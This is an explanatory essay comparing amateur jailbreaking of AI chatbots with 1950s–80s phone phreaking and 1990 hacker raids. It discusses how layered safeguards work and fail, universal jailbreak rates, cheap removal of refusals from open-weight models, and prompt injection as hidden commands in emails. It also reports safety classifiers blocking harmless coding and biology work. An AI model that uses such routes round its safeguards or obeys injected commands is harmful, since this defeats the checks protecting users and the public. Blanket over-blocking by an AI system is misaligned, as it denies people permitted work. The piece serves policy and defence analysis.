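# How amateur communities unlock AI systems, and what phone phreaking and DIY biology teach about responding to them

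## Unlocks, informal networks and the ways authorities respond

An unlock is a way to use an ability of a technical system that the owner withholds, blocks or does not know about. Amateurs have been finding unlocks for decades. Phone phreaks explored the American telephone network from the 1950s and learned to control parts of it. Computer hackers followed, then hobbyists who practise biology outside institutions and, since 2022, members of online forums who trade ways round the restrictions on AI chatbots. Companies and governments have responded sometimes with jobs and prize money and sometimes with police raids. People still disagree about which response does more good, and AI companies now face this question without knowing everything their systems can do.

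### Jailbreaks and elicitation

A jailbreak gets past a block. The word became common among phone owners who removed the manufacturer's restrictions to install apps from outside the official app store, and it now also covers ways around an AI model's safeguards. In both cases the company knows the ability is there and has decided not to offer it.

Elicitation means drawing out an ability that a model already has, whether or not anything blocks it. Much of it breaks no rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, immediately answered that it was a sugar cube. Another system, which wrote out its reasoning first, considered a pencil and a candle before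 settling on a coffee bean. The second system had extra training in reasoning, so the difference may not come only from writing out the steps, but a user can often get part of the same gain by asking an ordinary model to work in steps.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) provides cleaner evidence. Its experiments used models that were far better than people at guessing a blogger's gender from the text alone. Neither prompts built on imperfect human labels nor the usual commercial training drew out all of that skill. Elicitation also cannot supply what training left out. When the researchers built a test in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem matched that preference.

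Different ways of prompting, steering or retraining a model expose different fractions of what it can do, and *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) treats any set of test results as a lower bound that better elicitation raises. Professional testers see this often. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that the same model did better on hacking exercises after two weeks of work on the tools and instructions around it. The institute accepts that it may generally underestimate what models can do. If a state laboratory with privileged access cannot list all of a model's abilities, there is plenty left for patient amateurs to find.

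### Safeguards, and where they stop

Developers train a language model on billions or trillions of examples instead of programming its skills line by line. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. Over weeks or months, the model gains broad knowledge and some abilities that are hard to predict even for someone who knows every detail of the training. A second, shorter stage shapes how the model behaves, largely by rewarding answers that people rate well.

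Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep an AI model from giving harmful help. Companies layer them because each one has gaps. The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests, then attacks it with jailbreaks and trains it to resist those too. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer needs examples of a failure before training against it, so attackers keep finding failures first.

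Classifiers are smaller AI systems around the model that check requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This happened, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. The outermost layer is account monitoring. A harmful project can consist of questions that each look innocent, so companies also search past traffic for patterns and may close the accounts of people who seem to be misusing the model.

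Anthropic offered the same underlying model as Fable 5 to a small group of cyber defenders, under the name Claude Mythos 5 and with some of the safeguards lifted. Fable 5 therefore still had the abilities that worried the company, and a jailbreak is a way to get past the safeguards that block them.

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put sophisticated attackers' success rate at bypassing AI safeguards at about half when they had ten attempts. By then, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, but the effort required varied enormously. One model took an expert 10 minutes to break with a publicly available method, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method. Both times are for biological misuse, one of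 the best-defended subjects, and the institute often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to break. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, while acknowledging that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. The company says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

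None of this binds a person who runs an open-weight model at home, meaning one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the user can leave out the classifiers. No company can monitor the use or install a repair. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already on private machines. Anything the developer kept out of the training data stays out of the model unless someone adds it back. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data beforehand resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though filtering may also weaken useful abilities.

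Open-weight models used to be weak enough for this to matter less. In late 2025, the UK institute reported that the gap between them and the best closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

### Informal networks

An informal network is a group of people who practise a skill together with no licence and no employer or institution responsible for them. A company laboratory may do the same work, but the company chooses the target, pays for the work and can tell its staff to keep quiet until a fix is ready. A university has safety officers and ethics boards, and its researchers usually publish under their own names. A criminal gang works for money and has every reason to hide. Members of an informal network may share only an interest. They tend to join by turning up and to gain standing by making discoveries. None of them can sign an agreement that binds the rest,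 which is a problem for an authority that wants to negotiate.

The categories describe roles, and one person can hold several. A security engineer may test systems for an employer and also post under a pseudonym. A graduate student may learn a method on a forum and publish a paper on it, while another member may sell the method. A measure aimed at the seller can easily affect the engineer and the student too.

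Companies struggle with this overlap even when they try to allow for it. In July 2026 Anthropic set out which cybersecurity tasks Fable 5's classifiers should block. It classed breaking into systems to test them, and writing code to exploit a flaw, as work that professionals do every day and criminals also do. The company said the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and it planned to block such requests until it had better ways to admit known good actors. An amateur with harmless intentions fails that test because nobody has authorised the work.

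### Engagement, enforcement and technical repair

Engagement means working with the practitioners through outreach, codes of conduct, contests, hiring, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws. Enforcement means punishing or excluding people through prosecution, lawsuits, account bans, forum closures, and orders to withdraw a product. Technical repair means changing the system so that an unlock no longer works for anyone.

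Closing an account is enforcement, even if software does it, because it acts on a person and leaves the unlock working for everyone else. Adding a classifier is repair, because it treats a curious teenager and an extortionist alike. In practice, the responses affect one another. A bounty is worth paying mainly because the report leads to a repair, and a threat of prosecution can discourage people from reporting.

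### Five yardsticks

Harm done matters most and is the hardest to measure. It should be compared with what people could have done anyway. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the danger that a model's release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Anthropic uses the same idea in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. The company's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw when no other tool could find it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get a 0 today because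 every scanner detects the flaw.

The logic is sound, but a company that grades jailbreaks of its own products has an interest in grading them as minor. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes the bypass as minor, on the grounds that several weaker models could find the same flaws. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, described the severity as contested.

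The number of people who use an unlock is a separate matter from the harm it can do. The same method calls for a different response when three specialists keep it to themselves than when thousands can copy it from a web page. A larger group contains more people who might misuse an unlock, but also more who might report it.

Authorities often see less as they drive more people away. A company that hosts its own model can inspect the traffic. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. If a jailbreaker gives up on such a service and downloads an open-weight model, the company can no longer see what they do and knows less about jailbreaking.

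Speed of repair is how quickly an unlock stops working after its discovery. A developer can sometimes block a single technique on a hosted model quickly. Within 18 days of the government's intervention over the Amazon report, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure does not measure resistance to new techniques. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users do not have to install it.

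The other four make AI systems less useful to legitimate users. The classifier that stopped the Amazon technique also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 went on sale with almost all biology questions blocked, and two months later a revised classifier cut diversions to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Professional drug research remained restricted even then. In September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the successor model, Fable 5.1, because it was better at hacking. Professional network defenders have complained the loudest. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow down defenders during an incident while attackers work without such constraints. Cisco sells security products, so it is not neutral, but Anthropic acknowledges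 that its classifiers block some harmless work by design.

### Why cause is hard to show

Unlike a drug trial, these cases have no untreated group to show what would have happened without the authorities' response. Nobody can observe a Bell System whose managers left the phone phreaks alone, or a June 2026 in which the government ignored the Amazon report. Comparing one case with another helps only a little, because authorities tend to respond most harshly where they already expect the most damage. Harsh enforcement will then be associated with bad outcomes even if it does some good.

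Different kinds of response also happen at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities immediately. By 30 June the company had the new classifier and had opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks, and the government had lifted its order. Enforcement, repair and engagement all took place within three weeks, so if jailbreaks of Fable 5 became rarer in July, nobody could say with confidence which of them caused the decline.

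The jump from 10 minutes to seven hours in the UK AI Security Institute's tests has the same problem. It compares two different models, and companies were adding several kinds of safeguard over that period. The institute has some evidence against one other explanation, that more capable models are harder to fool. General ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack among models in a public attack contest. The institute plausibly credits companies' work on their defences, but its figures do not separate the effects of better training, better classifiers and outsiders' reports of vulnerabilities.

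Finally, these people have reasons to hide, and a response can change how well they hide as well as what they do. When a forum closes, its members may have given up, or they may have moved to a private channel or another tool, a shift known as displacement. An observer who can see only the closed forum cannot tell which happened.

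## Phone phreaks and the Bell System, 1955 to 1984

For most of the twentieth century the Bell System, a group of companies under AT&T, ran most of the American telephone network as a legal monopoly. By 1960 AT&T was the largest corporation in the world, with more than a million employees. Phone phreaks explored its network for pleasure and often made free calls along the way. Phil Lapsley, who spent years researching their history and discussed his findings in The Verge's 2013 interview *Their only crime was curiosity*, dates the earliest phreak he could find to 1955. AT&T knew by the early 1960s that a flaw let outsiders control its long-distance lines, and it was still removing that flaw at the end of the 1970s.

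### Commands on the voice line

Operators once connected every long-distance call by hand. After the Second World War, the number of calls grew too fast for that, so Bell's engineers moved much of the work to switching machines, which needed a way to pass along the number being called. Around 1950, AT&T chose audible tones for this. A pair of simultaneous tones represented each digit, and a single tone at 2,600 cycles per second marked a long-distance line as idle.

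A call from New York to St Louis went roughly like this. Equipment at the New York end recorded the number for billing and took an idle long-distance line. It switched off the 2,600-cycle tone, which readied the machine in St Louis for instructions. It then sent a start signal, the digits and an end signal. The St Louis machine rang the number or passed the call down another line. When the caller hung up, the 2,600-cycle tone came back on and the connection ended.

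All these signals travelled over the same circuit as the conversation. Engineers call it in-band signalling when a system's control commands go through the same channel as its users' content. This spared AT&T from paying for separate lines for commands, and it was safe as long as only operators and switching machines produced the tones. But the machines could not distinguish a tone played into a caller's mouthpiece from one produced by Bell's own equipment.

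A phreak could therefore dial a free number, such as a car-rental firm's, and play the 2,600-cycle tone while it rang. The distant machine dropped the call, as if the caller had hung up. When the tone stopped, the machine was ready for a new number, which the phreak then sent. The billing record showed only a call to a free number. In *Public Affairs; Phone Phreaks*, a National Public Radio documentary from February 1973, Russell acted out the sequence with simulated tones. He rang a toll-free number in St Louis, took over the line and called the recorded time in France, Italy, Germany and Australia.

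Most phreaks made the tones with a blue box, a device with 12 or 13 push-buttons that worked much like an operator's keyboard. The first one the company found, in 1961, happened to be blue, according to *Fun with Dick and Jane*, a 1978 article by Gum and Oxford in AT&T's own magazine. The tones only had to be within about 2% of the right pitch, and some early phreaks recorded theirs from a home electric organ.

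A few phreaks needed no electronics. John Draper, the most famous phreak, called himself Captain Crunch after a cereal-box toy whistle that sounded at exactly 2,600 cycles per second. *Phreaking Politics in Modern America* (Bruggeman, 2026) credits another phreak, Sid Bernay, with discovering the whistle trick years earlier, though newspapers and AT&T's magazine described it as Draper's.

### How outsiders learned the system

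Joe Engressia, who was blind from birth and had perfect pitch, found the tone by accident as a boy. Bored at a babysitter's house, he used to dial disconnected numbers because the recorded announcements were free and he liked the voices. One day he whistled while listening, and the recording stopped. He tried it again until he was sure his whistle was the cause, then whistled in short bursts, as if dialling, and heard a call go through. He told Russell he worked out the rest by asking himself why each thing happened.

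Engressia also questioned anyone who knew more than he did. When a telephone repairman was due, he prepared his questions days ahead and had his mother make sandwiches to keep the man talking. At age seven he called the local exchange to ask about a type of switch, and the engineer who answered invited him in for a tour. Later he saved for bus fares to exchanges in other towns.

Bell had published much of what the others needed. A 1950 advertisement compared long-distance dialling to playing a tune on a keyboard, and a company film included the actual tones. The *Bell System Technical Journal* carried articles in 1954 and 1960 that Bruggeman calls nearly a step-by-step guide. He attributes this openness to Bell's monopoly, because a company without competitors had little reason to guard its methods. An engineering student, whom journalists gave the pseudonym Al Gilbertson, found the frequencies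 in his college library and had a working blue box about twelve hours later. Joseph Doherty, AT&T's head of corporate security, admitted to Russell that the company's candour "has come back to plague us".

More secrecy would have slowed people like Gilbertson, but probably not the most persistent. Engressia, for example, had no journal to learn from. Lapsley writes that by 1962 a group of Harvard students understood the network so well that many telephone experts could not follow what they had done even ten years later. The students had learned by listening to the sounds on the line and puzzling over them.

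Some of the best phreaks got what they wanted by ringing Bell employees, pretending to be colleagues and using the right jargon, a method they called social engineering. Gilbertson told Russell that a phreak might listen in on a manager's line to learn how the man spoke and whom he asked for favours, then imitate him. According to Lapsley's website, History of Phone Phreaking, phreaks also searched the company's rubbish for documents and crept into its buildings at night to wire up their own telephones.

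Most phreaks were young, white and male, and many studied engineering. Blind teenagers played an unusually large part. When Gilbertson gave the journalist Ron Rosenbaum a list of the twelve people at the centre of the network, he marked five as blind. Acute hearing and loneliness both contributed to their involvement. Engressia said that calling strangers in other countries "makes my whole world so much bigger".

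Howard Becker, a sociologist at Northwestern University, told Russell that phreaking was a kind of amateur science. He said phreaks studied the telephone company's secrets as scientists study nature's, shared what they found and let others check it. He did not think this settled whether cheating the company was right. Engressia doubted that most of his callers were scientists of any sort. He said that some phreaked for kicks and others to save money or spite the establishment, and that people who cared only about the system were "pretty rare".

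### Shared lines and guarded finds

For years many phreaks worked alone, unaware that others existed. They met through faults in the network. Telephone exchanges had pairs of test numbers, and two people who dialled a pair at the same time could talk to each other without charge. Other quirks joined a dozen or more callers at once. Russell reported conversations that ran for weeks or months, with hundreds of people dropping in.

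Gilbertson learned of the phone phreak community on the day newspapers reported his arrest for making blue boxes. That evening, phreaks in Seattle, Florida, New York and California phoned him, and one call led to a conference call routed through a switching station in British Columbia. Rosenbaum (1971) explains in the *Esquire* article *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* that they told Gilbertson their secrets because they thought a man the phone company was after must be trustworthy.

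Phreaks did not trust everyone. Draper told Rosenbaum that he and his friends had compiled a long list of free test numbers, but he would not show it to him. One leading New York phreak kept his line permanently engaged, so only callers skilled enough to break into it could reach him. In a radio interview before his arrest, Draper said that he never stayed in one place and kept his numbers on a tape he could wipe. He believed that a friend had got into trouble because too many people knew about him, and he advised telling nobody. The caution made sense, since some phreaks who came under investigation informed on their friends.

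The *Youth International Party Line*, or *YIPL*, by contrast, treated free calls as a protest. Abbie Hoffman, a leader of the anti-war protest group known as the Yippies, founded the newsletter in June 1971 with Alan Fierstein, a Cornell engineering student who wrote as Al Bell. AT&T built military systems, and since 1966 a 10% federal tax on telephone bills had helped to pay for the war in Vietnam. The editors promised to print every useful idea that readers sent in and urged them to photocopy each issue. They published hundreds of wiring diagrams, as well as advice on using other people's telephone credit cards. In 1973 the newsletter changed its name to *TAP*, and its editors soon announced that it was no longer political.

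A few friends could keep a discovery to themselves for years, but once one of them sent it to *YIPL*, anyone could get it by mail. Draper's silence could keep a method secret only if everyone else who knew it kept quiet too.

### What leaving out the codes achieved

Rosenbaum's article appeared in October 1971 and made the phreaks famous. He printed the tones for only a few digits so that nobody could build a blue box from the magazine alone. Steve Wozniak, then an engineering student, at first took the story for fiction. He showed it to his friend Steve Jobs, and the two found the missing tones in an engineering journal in a library. They built blue boxes and sold them in Wozniak's college dormitory, earning about $6,000. Rosenbaum heard this from Jobs in the 1980s and recounts it in *Annotation Tuesday!*, a later Nieman Storyboard commentary on the article.

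Leaving the codes out of the article did not keep them secret, because they had been in print for years. Gilbertson said in the article that the frequencies were in a technical journal written mainly by Bell Laboratories engineers, and that Bell was pulling the issue from engineering libraries. That was almost all a determined reader needed to find them. The attempt to withdraw the journal also failed, since at least one library still had the codes. The article had also revealed that the trick worked, which was more valuable than a list of tones, since Wozniak did not look for the codes until he believed it did.

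In August 1972, ten months after the *Esquire* article, *YIPL* printed a diagram for a blue box. Russell's programme in February 1973 still cut the frequencies out of its interviews. This may have kept the broadcaster within the law, but it can hardly have protected the secrecy of the frequencies by then.

The authorities responded more harshly to *Ramparts*, a radical San Francisco magazine, and seized its June 1972 issue, which contained instructions for cheating the telephone company at home. Later writers, Bruggeman among them, describe the article as a guide to the blue box. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, whose host read the article, it was about the mute box, which fitted inside the recipient's telephone. Normally an exchange started charging when it got a signal that someone had answered. The mute box stopped that signal, so the caller paid nothing.

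The difference matters because a mute box was far easier to make. About two months after the *Ramparts* article, Fierstein spoke under the name Al Bell at a convention of phreaks in a run-down New York hotel. He told the audience that they might not have heard much about the article because it had been suppressed. He then demonstrated an improved mute box that cost less than a dollar and that, he said, a child could build. The seizure may have kept the plans from some ordinary subscribers, but it did not stop them from reaching the people most likely to use and share them.

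Leaving out a detail still deters some readers, those who would copy a recipe but not spend an afternoon in a library, although nobody counted how many people gave up at that point. The phone codes were poorly suited to this because the missing part was already public and fairly easy to work out by ear. Withholding a detail is more likely to work when it is unpublished and hard to work out.

### Secret monitoring and open prosecution

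AT&T first tried to measure the problem. In 1962 it started Project Greenstar, a secret programme that tested long-distance calls for signs of fraud. According to The Verge, it tapped the lines of millions of customers. Lapsley interviewed two people involved, a security specialist at Bell Laboratories and William Caming, AT&T's lawyer for privacy and fraud. They told him that the company wanted to know whether thousands of people could misuse the network or only about twenty, because fixing it might cost a billion dollars. Caming had concluded that the monitoring was legal. The company kept it secret because phreaks who knew about it would have avoided it, which would have spoiled the statistics.

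Greenstar became public during congressional hearings in 1975. In 1978 Gum and Oxford's article in AT&T's magazine gave a gentler account of a trial that matches Greenstar in date and purpose, though the article does not use that name. They say that privacy was a "prime consideration" and that machines did all the scanning. They also write that the trial showed illegal calling was widespread and led to successful prosecutions of major offenders, many of them linked to organised crime. Secrecy did harm here too, because for more than a decade the company used the programme's results against defendants while the public knew nothing about it.

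Until the early 1970s Bell usually interviewed amateurs and let them off with a warning. Doherty told Russell that this had been too lenient and that prosecution was now the rule. He argued that half a dozen well-publicised cases might deter a hundred times as many people. He was guessing, and acknowledged that a company can never compare its security spending with what that spending has prevented.

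The number of cases rose. Russell estimates 50 arrests and 20 convictions for phreaking in 1972. Gum and Oxford report 160 arrests and 144 convictions for using electronic devices in 1976. Convictions thus rose from 40% to 90% of arrests, though some of the 1972 cases were probably still in the courts when Russell counted them. Caming put the total at about a thousand over the decade to the mid-1970s.

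Hobbyists had found the unlock, but much of the demand for it came from others, and many of the people caught were not phreaks in the usual sense. Raids in September 1972 led to 14 arrests, mostly of middle-class businessmen who wanted to cut their firms' telephone bills. Kleinfield reported in *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system* (*New York Times*, April 1978) that nearly half of the 653 blue-box users whom the company had questioned were businessmen. Criminals were the next largest group, because blue-box calls left no record. Gilbertson told Rosenbaum that a crime syndicate's front man in Las Vegas had ordered a thousand boxes at $300 each to use for betting.

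Fraud was hard to prove even when the telephone company could detect it. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints part of the National Wiretap Commission's hearings, where witnesses explained why. Between April and October 1973, the telephone company in Las Vegas gave the FBI about 32 suspicious numbers. One sign of fraud was a call of twenty minutes or more to an airline's information desk. Agents got a search warrant, waited nearby until a technician radioed that someone was using a device, and then went in. Five cases led to indictments, and federal prosecutors declined seven more. In one of the seven, a man had built a box two and a half feet long, which his wife used once a week to call her mother in Miami.

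The method suited Las Vegas because the city was small, with wide streets and low buildings. The FBI agent in charge, who had spent ten years in Chicago, thought the method would be almost impossible to use in a block of flats there. Federal law did not ban owning a blue box, so the agents had to show that a particular person had used one. In other cities the company often could not show this. One investigation that Caming described involved 16 telephone companies and lasted about nine months.

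Draper's case got the most attention. The authorities arrested him in May 1972, and a federal grand jury indicted him on seven counts. Six counts were dropped, and the court convicted him of using a tone device to make a free call to Australia. The judge fined him $1,000, put him on probation for five years and warned that any more phreaking would mean five years in prison. Lapsley says the call lasted three minutes and finds it hard to see how it deserved a felony conviction.

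Punishment did not stop Draper. By April 1978 he had been arrested a second time in California, had served four months in jail and was facing new charges in Pennsylvania. He denied them to Kleinfield but later pleaded guilty, and that August a court there sentenced him to between three and six months. Punishment may still have deterred others, since a man already famous for phreaking had more to give up by quitting than a businessman trying to save on his phone bill.

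Prosecution also made one phreak share what he knew more freely. Alongside Gum and Oxford's article, AT&T's magazine printed an interview with a prominent former phreak, whom it left unnamed. He said he had been "very tight-lipped" before his arrest but talked more freely afterwards because the publicity had already harmed him. By the time of the interview he was helping *TAP*, hoping that if more people had the information, there would be less pressure on any one of them.

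### What the phreaks cost AT&T

AT&T put its losses to long-distance fraud in 1977 at about $27 million. That figure includes calls on invalid credit cards and calls charged to a stranger's number, though writers sometimes attribute all of it to phreaks. According to Gum and Oxford, provable losses from electronic devices came to about $1 million a year, although the real total might be many times higher. Kleinfield gives the company's long-distance revenue for 1977 as $18 billion, so all the fraud together came to about 0.15% of revenue, and the provable electronic part to less than 0.01%.

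Rosenbaum has mentioned a much higher figure of $50 million a year. Decades after his article appeared, he learned that an internal company memo had vouched for its accuracy and put losses from phreaking at that amount. His account is second-hand and does not give the memo's date or method. If the memo came from the early 1970s, as its subject suggests, it is hard to reconcile with Doherty's public statement in 1973 that actual losses were not great.

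The two figures probably measured different things. AT&T's $27 million covered the losses it knew about, while an estimate in a memo on the network's vulnerability would plausibly include a guess at undetected calls. The higher figure could also be an overestimate. The published figure is the better guide to known fraud of every kind, but neither is a reliable measure of losses from blue boxes.

Both numbers may also overstate the harm if they are based on the full price of each stolen call. Many of the phreaks' calls went to recorded weather reports or back to a second telephone in the same room, and nobody would have paid for them. This argument does not apply to the businessmen, who would presumably have paid for their calls. The former phreak in AT&T's magazine said that he called late at night, when the lines were idle, but conceded that there would be a problem if everyone did the same.

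Some of the damage did not appear in the telephone company's accounts. Phreaks could listen to strangers' conversations by tricking the operators who checked whether a line was engaged, and the Justice Department treated this eavesdropping as a felony. In New York, three blue-box users sold calls to poor people at rates they claimed were discounted but were higher than normal. The telephone company charged the customers again when it detected the calls, and more than 300 people lost money.

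Several phreaks told Russell that they could wreck corporate computers or take over the telephone system. Engressia agreed that they could get into computers but disagreed that they could bring down the network. He said that jamming the lines of even one city would take thousands of people.

### The phreaks who wanted a job

Engressia had wanted to work for the telephone company since childhood, and in the early 1970s he decided that getting arrested was the surest way to get hired. He reported faults to the company and left his number. When staff grew suspicious and checked his line, he made more free calls, 1,600 in one week, announcing each one and explaining how he did it. Police in Memphis arrested him, but Bell would not hire him, even after the city's mayor asked it to. Two days after he had given up hope, a small independent company about 15 miles away offered him a job.

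He kept reporting faults to AT&T's staff while he worked elsewhere, and in 1977 Mountain Bell, the AT&T company in Denver, hired him to analyse network problems. Reporting faults had helped get him arrested a few years earlier. Some phreaks accused him of selling out when he took his first telephone job, but others kept asking him for advice. He warned younger ones that they might get away with phreaking for five years or for five days.

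The unnamed phreak in AT&T's magazine had less luck. He and his friends used to tell the company's engineers about faulty circuits, partly because they wanted good lines. He said he had often offered to work for AT&T as a consultant, and it had always refused. A company might reasonably decline to employ someone with a fraud conviction. AT&T could have taken the reports without employing him, but only if individual engineers were willing to listen, because the company's policy was to prosecute people like him and publicise the results.

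People who favour leniency often point to Apple, which Jobs and Wozniak founded a few years after selling their blue boxes. Jobs said that Apple would not have existed without the boxes, and Lapsley suggests that an arrest might also have prevented it. That is possible, but Apple is the most successful company that any phreak founded, and nobody has followed the careers of the other phreaks. Engressia's case is more useful because it shows a company getting steady, skilled work from someone who had been doing it for free.

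### A separate channel

The lasting fix was to take the commands off the voice line. Under the new design, the exchange sends the dialled number over a separate data link between the switching machines, so whistling at 2,600 cycles per second into the phone no longer affects them.

AT&T could have done this earlier. Doherty told Russell in 1973 that the company already knew how to stop blue boxes but had held back because its losses did not justify rebuilding so much of the network. He said AT&T was moving towards separate signalling anyway, which would eventually get rid of the problem. The phreaks may have strengthened the argument for the new system, but his account does not suggest that they were the reason for it.

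Nobody outside the company could tell how long the change would take. In 1971 Gilbertson guessed it would take twenty years and a few billion dollars. Fierstein told the 1972 convention that the old system would be obsolete by 1978 and that phreaks should make the most of the time left. Russell reported that the new system would not be fully in place until 2000. In 1978 AT&T expected calls across much of the country to use the separate channel by 1981, and a version called Signaling System 7 became the standard during the 1980s.

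Meanwhile, the company got better at catching people. By 1978, computers were scanning much of the network for the sound of blue and black boxes (a black box, like a mute box, made incoming calls free). They printed out the caller's number almost at once. New York Telephone installed the latest equipment in the summer of 1977 and had seized about 35 blue boxes by the following April. People who kept their calls short and used pay phones could still avoid being caught. The former phreak in AT&T's magazine claimed that the company already had equipment to block 95% to 98% of blue boxes and was wasting money on investigators. He had an obvious grievance, but Doherty had said much the same about the technology five years earlier.

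### Why phreaking declined

*TAP* was losing subscribers by the late 1970s and closed in 1984, the year a court settlement broke up the Bell System. Bruggeman lists several causes, including better technology at Bell, steady prosecutions and the end of the war in Vietnam, which removed much of the political motive.

The arrests probably frightened off some casual users, but the risk to any one of them was small. If the *Wall Street Journal* was right when it suggested in the mid-1970s that tens of thousands of Americans had dabbled in phreaking, 160 arrests in a year meant less than a 2% chance of being caught, and much less for someone careful. Arrests also rose while blue boxes were spreading from hobbyists to businessmen and film actors. AT&T's total fraud losses reached a record in 1977, when there were 1,093 arrests for toll fraud of all kinds. But losses might have grown faster without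 the arrests, and most of the known losses had nothing to do with blue boxes, so the record does not show that the arrests failed.

Falling prices came too late to start phreaking's decline. Long-distance calls became much cheaper mainly as competition grew after the 1984 break-up, and by then *TAP* had been struggling for years. Cheaper calls would also have mattered far less to someone who rang Moscow to hear how the connection sounded than to a businessman with a large telephone bill.

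The separate signalling channel probably did more than anything else to end the blue box. It worked against everyone, including careful users whom investigators could not identify, however skilled they were with tones. Lapsley writes on his website that blue boxes no longer work. But fraud continued by other routes. The criminologists Bichler and Clarke describe swindles through pay phones and businesses' private exchanges, which the new signalling did not prevent.

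Phreaks driven by curiosity had already begun to move on to computers. In 1973 phreaks were telling Russell that the best sport was now breaking into computers over the telephone. *TAP*'s readers kept asking for more about computers and rarely got it. In 1984 a new magazine, *2600*, met that demand. It was named after the tone that had given phreaks access to the old network. If AT&T had rebuilt its lines ten years sooner, it would have saved some money and spared some people a criminal record, but many phreaks would probably have become computer hackers anyway.

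### The same flaw in language models

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (May 2024), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that language models share the telephone network's weakness. A model receives everything as text, including its developer's instructions, its user's request and any email or web page it has to read, with no firm barrier between commands and content. Someone can therefore hide a command in an email, and an AI assistant asked only to summarise the message may carry it out. This is called prompt injection. Schneier writes that developers can easily block any one such attack once they learn of it but cannot block the whole class.

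AT&T could separate the two channels because callers never needed to send commands to a switching machine. A language model is useful because the words people give it change what it does. Schneier concluded that commands cannot be separated from data in a model in the same way, and expected developers to rely on piecemeal defences: training models to resist attacks, filtering inputs and limiting what a model can access. He allowed that a researcher might one day find a way to separate them.

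The UK AI Security Institute's tests partly support him. Its experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but one later model took them far more work than an earlier one, so piecemeal defences can make an attack much harder without ruling it out. Limits on access can also reduce the damage. An assistant that can read emails from strangers but cannot send or delete anything is of little use to someone who hides an order in one of those emails.

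The comparison with whistled tones fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an outsider's text passes for a command, much as a whistle passed for a signal from Bell's equipment. In a jailbreak, the command comes from the user, who is supposed to give commands, but the developer objects to the request. Even perfectly separating the user's words from everyone else's would not block that request. Jailbreakers are more like the phreaks who rang an operator and used the right jargon to talk their way in, and moving the tones to another channel did not stop those phreaks.

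## Hackers from police raids to paid bug reports, 1990 to 2022

Many phone phreaks had turned to computers by the mid-1980s. In 1985 a 16-year-old and his friend started *Phrack*, an electronic newsletter named after "phreak" and "hack". Hackers swapped files and messages on bulletin boards, which were computers, often in somebody's home, that others dialled into by phone. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 widened the federal ban on entering computers without permission. The US Secret Service seized hackers' machines across the country in 1990, but in 2016 the Department of Defense paid hackers to attack its websites.

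### The raids of 1990

Operation Sundevil was a two-year investigation, led from Arizona, into computer break-ins and the trade in stolen credit-card numbers and long-distance codes. On 7 and 8 May 1990, 150 Secret Service agents and local police carried out about 27 searches in a dozen or more cities. Officials said losses might run to millions of dollars. According to the Associated Press' *Government Targets Computer Hackers* (1990), the only three arrests were on charges unrelated to computer crime. Officials thought hackers might have bought goods with stolen card numbers but could not name a case.

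In *PWN/Part01*, a *Phrack* news column, Phreak_Accident (1990) called the operation a witch hunt against any kid with a modem and an alias. The searches were themselves a punishment, because agents took whole computers. One of the seized computers ran Ripco, a popular bulletin board more than six years old. Its operator left a farewell on his answering machine because he did not expect to get the computer back.

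Nearly a year later, *Why 'The Legion of Doom' Has Little Fear of the Feds* (Lewyn and Schwartz, 1991) called Sundevil "a bust of another sort". In March 1992, campaigners who had sued to see the search warrants said the raids had still produced no indictments.

Prosecutors did better in Atlanta, where they could prove break-ins. Robert Riggs, Adam Grant and Franklin Darden, members of the Legion of Doom, pleaded guilty to charges over break-ins at the telephone company BellSouth. Computer underground Digest (1990) reported prison terms of 21 months for Riggs and 14 months each for the others, and an order to pay BellSouth $233,000.

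Riggs had also copied a BellSouth document about the 911 emergency system, using an account with no password. He sent it to Craig Neidorf, the college student who published *Phrack*, and Neidorf printed a shortened version in February 1989. Prosecutors charged Neidorf with ten felonies that carried up to 65 years in prison. They valued the document at $23,900 and said it would help hackers disrupt emergency calls.

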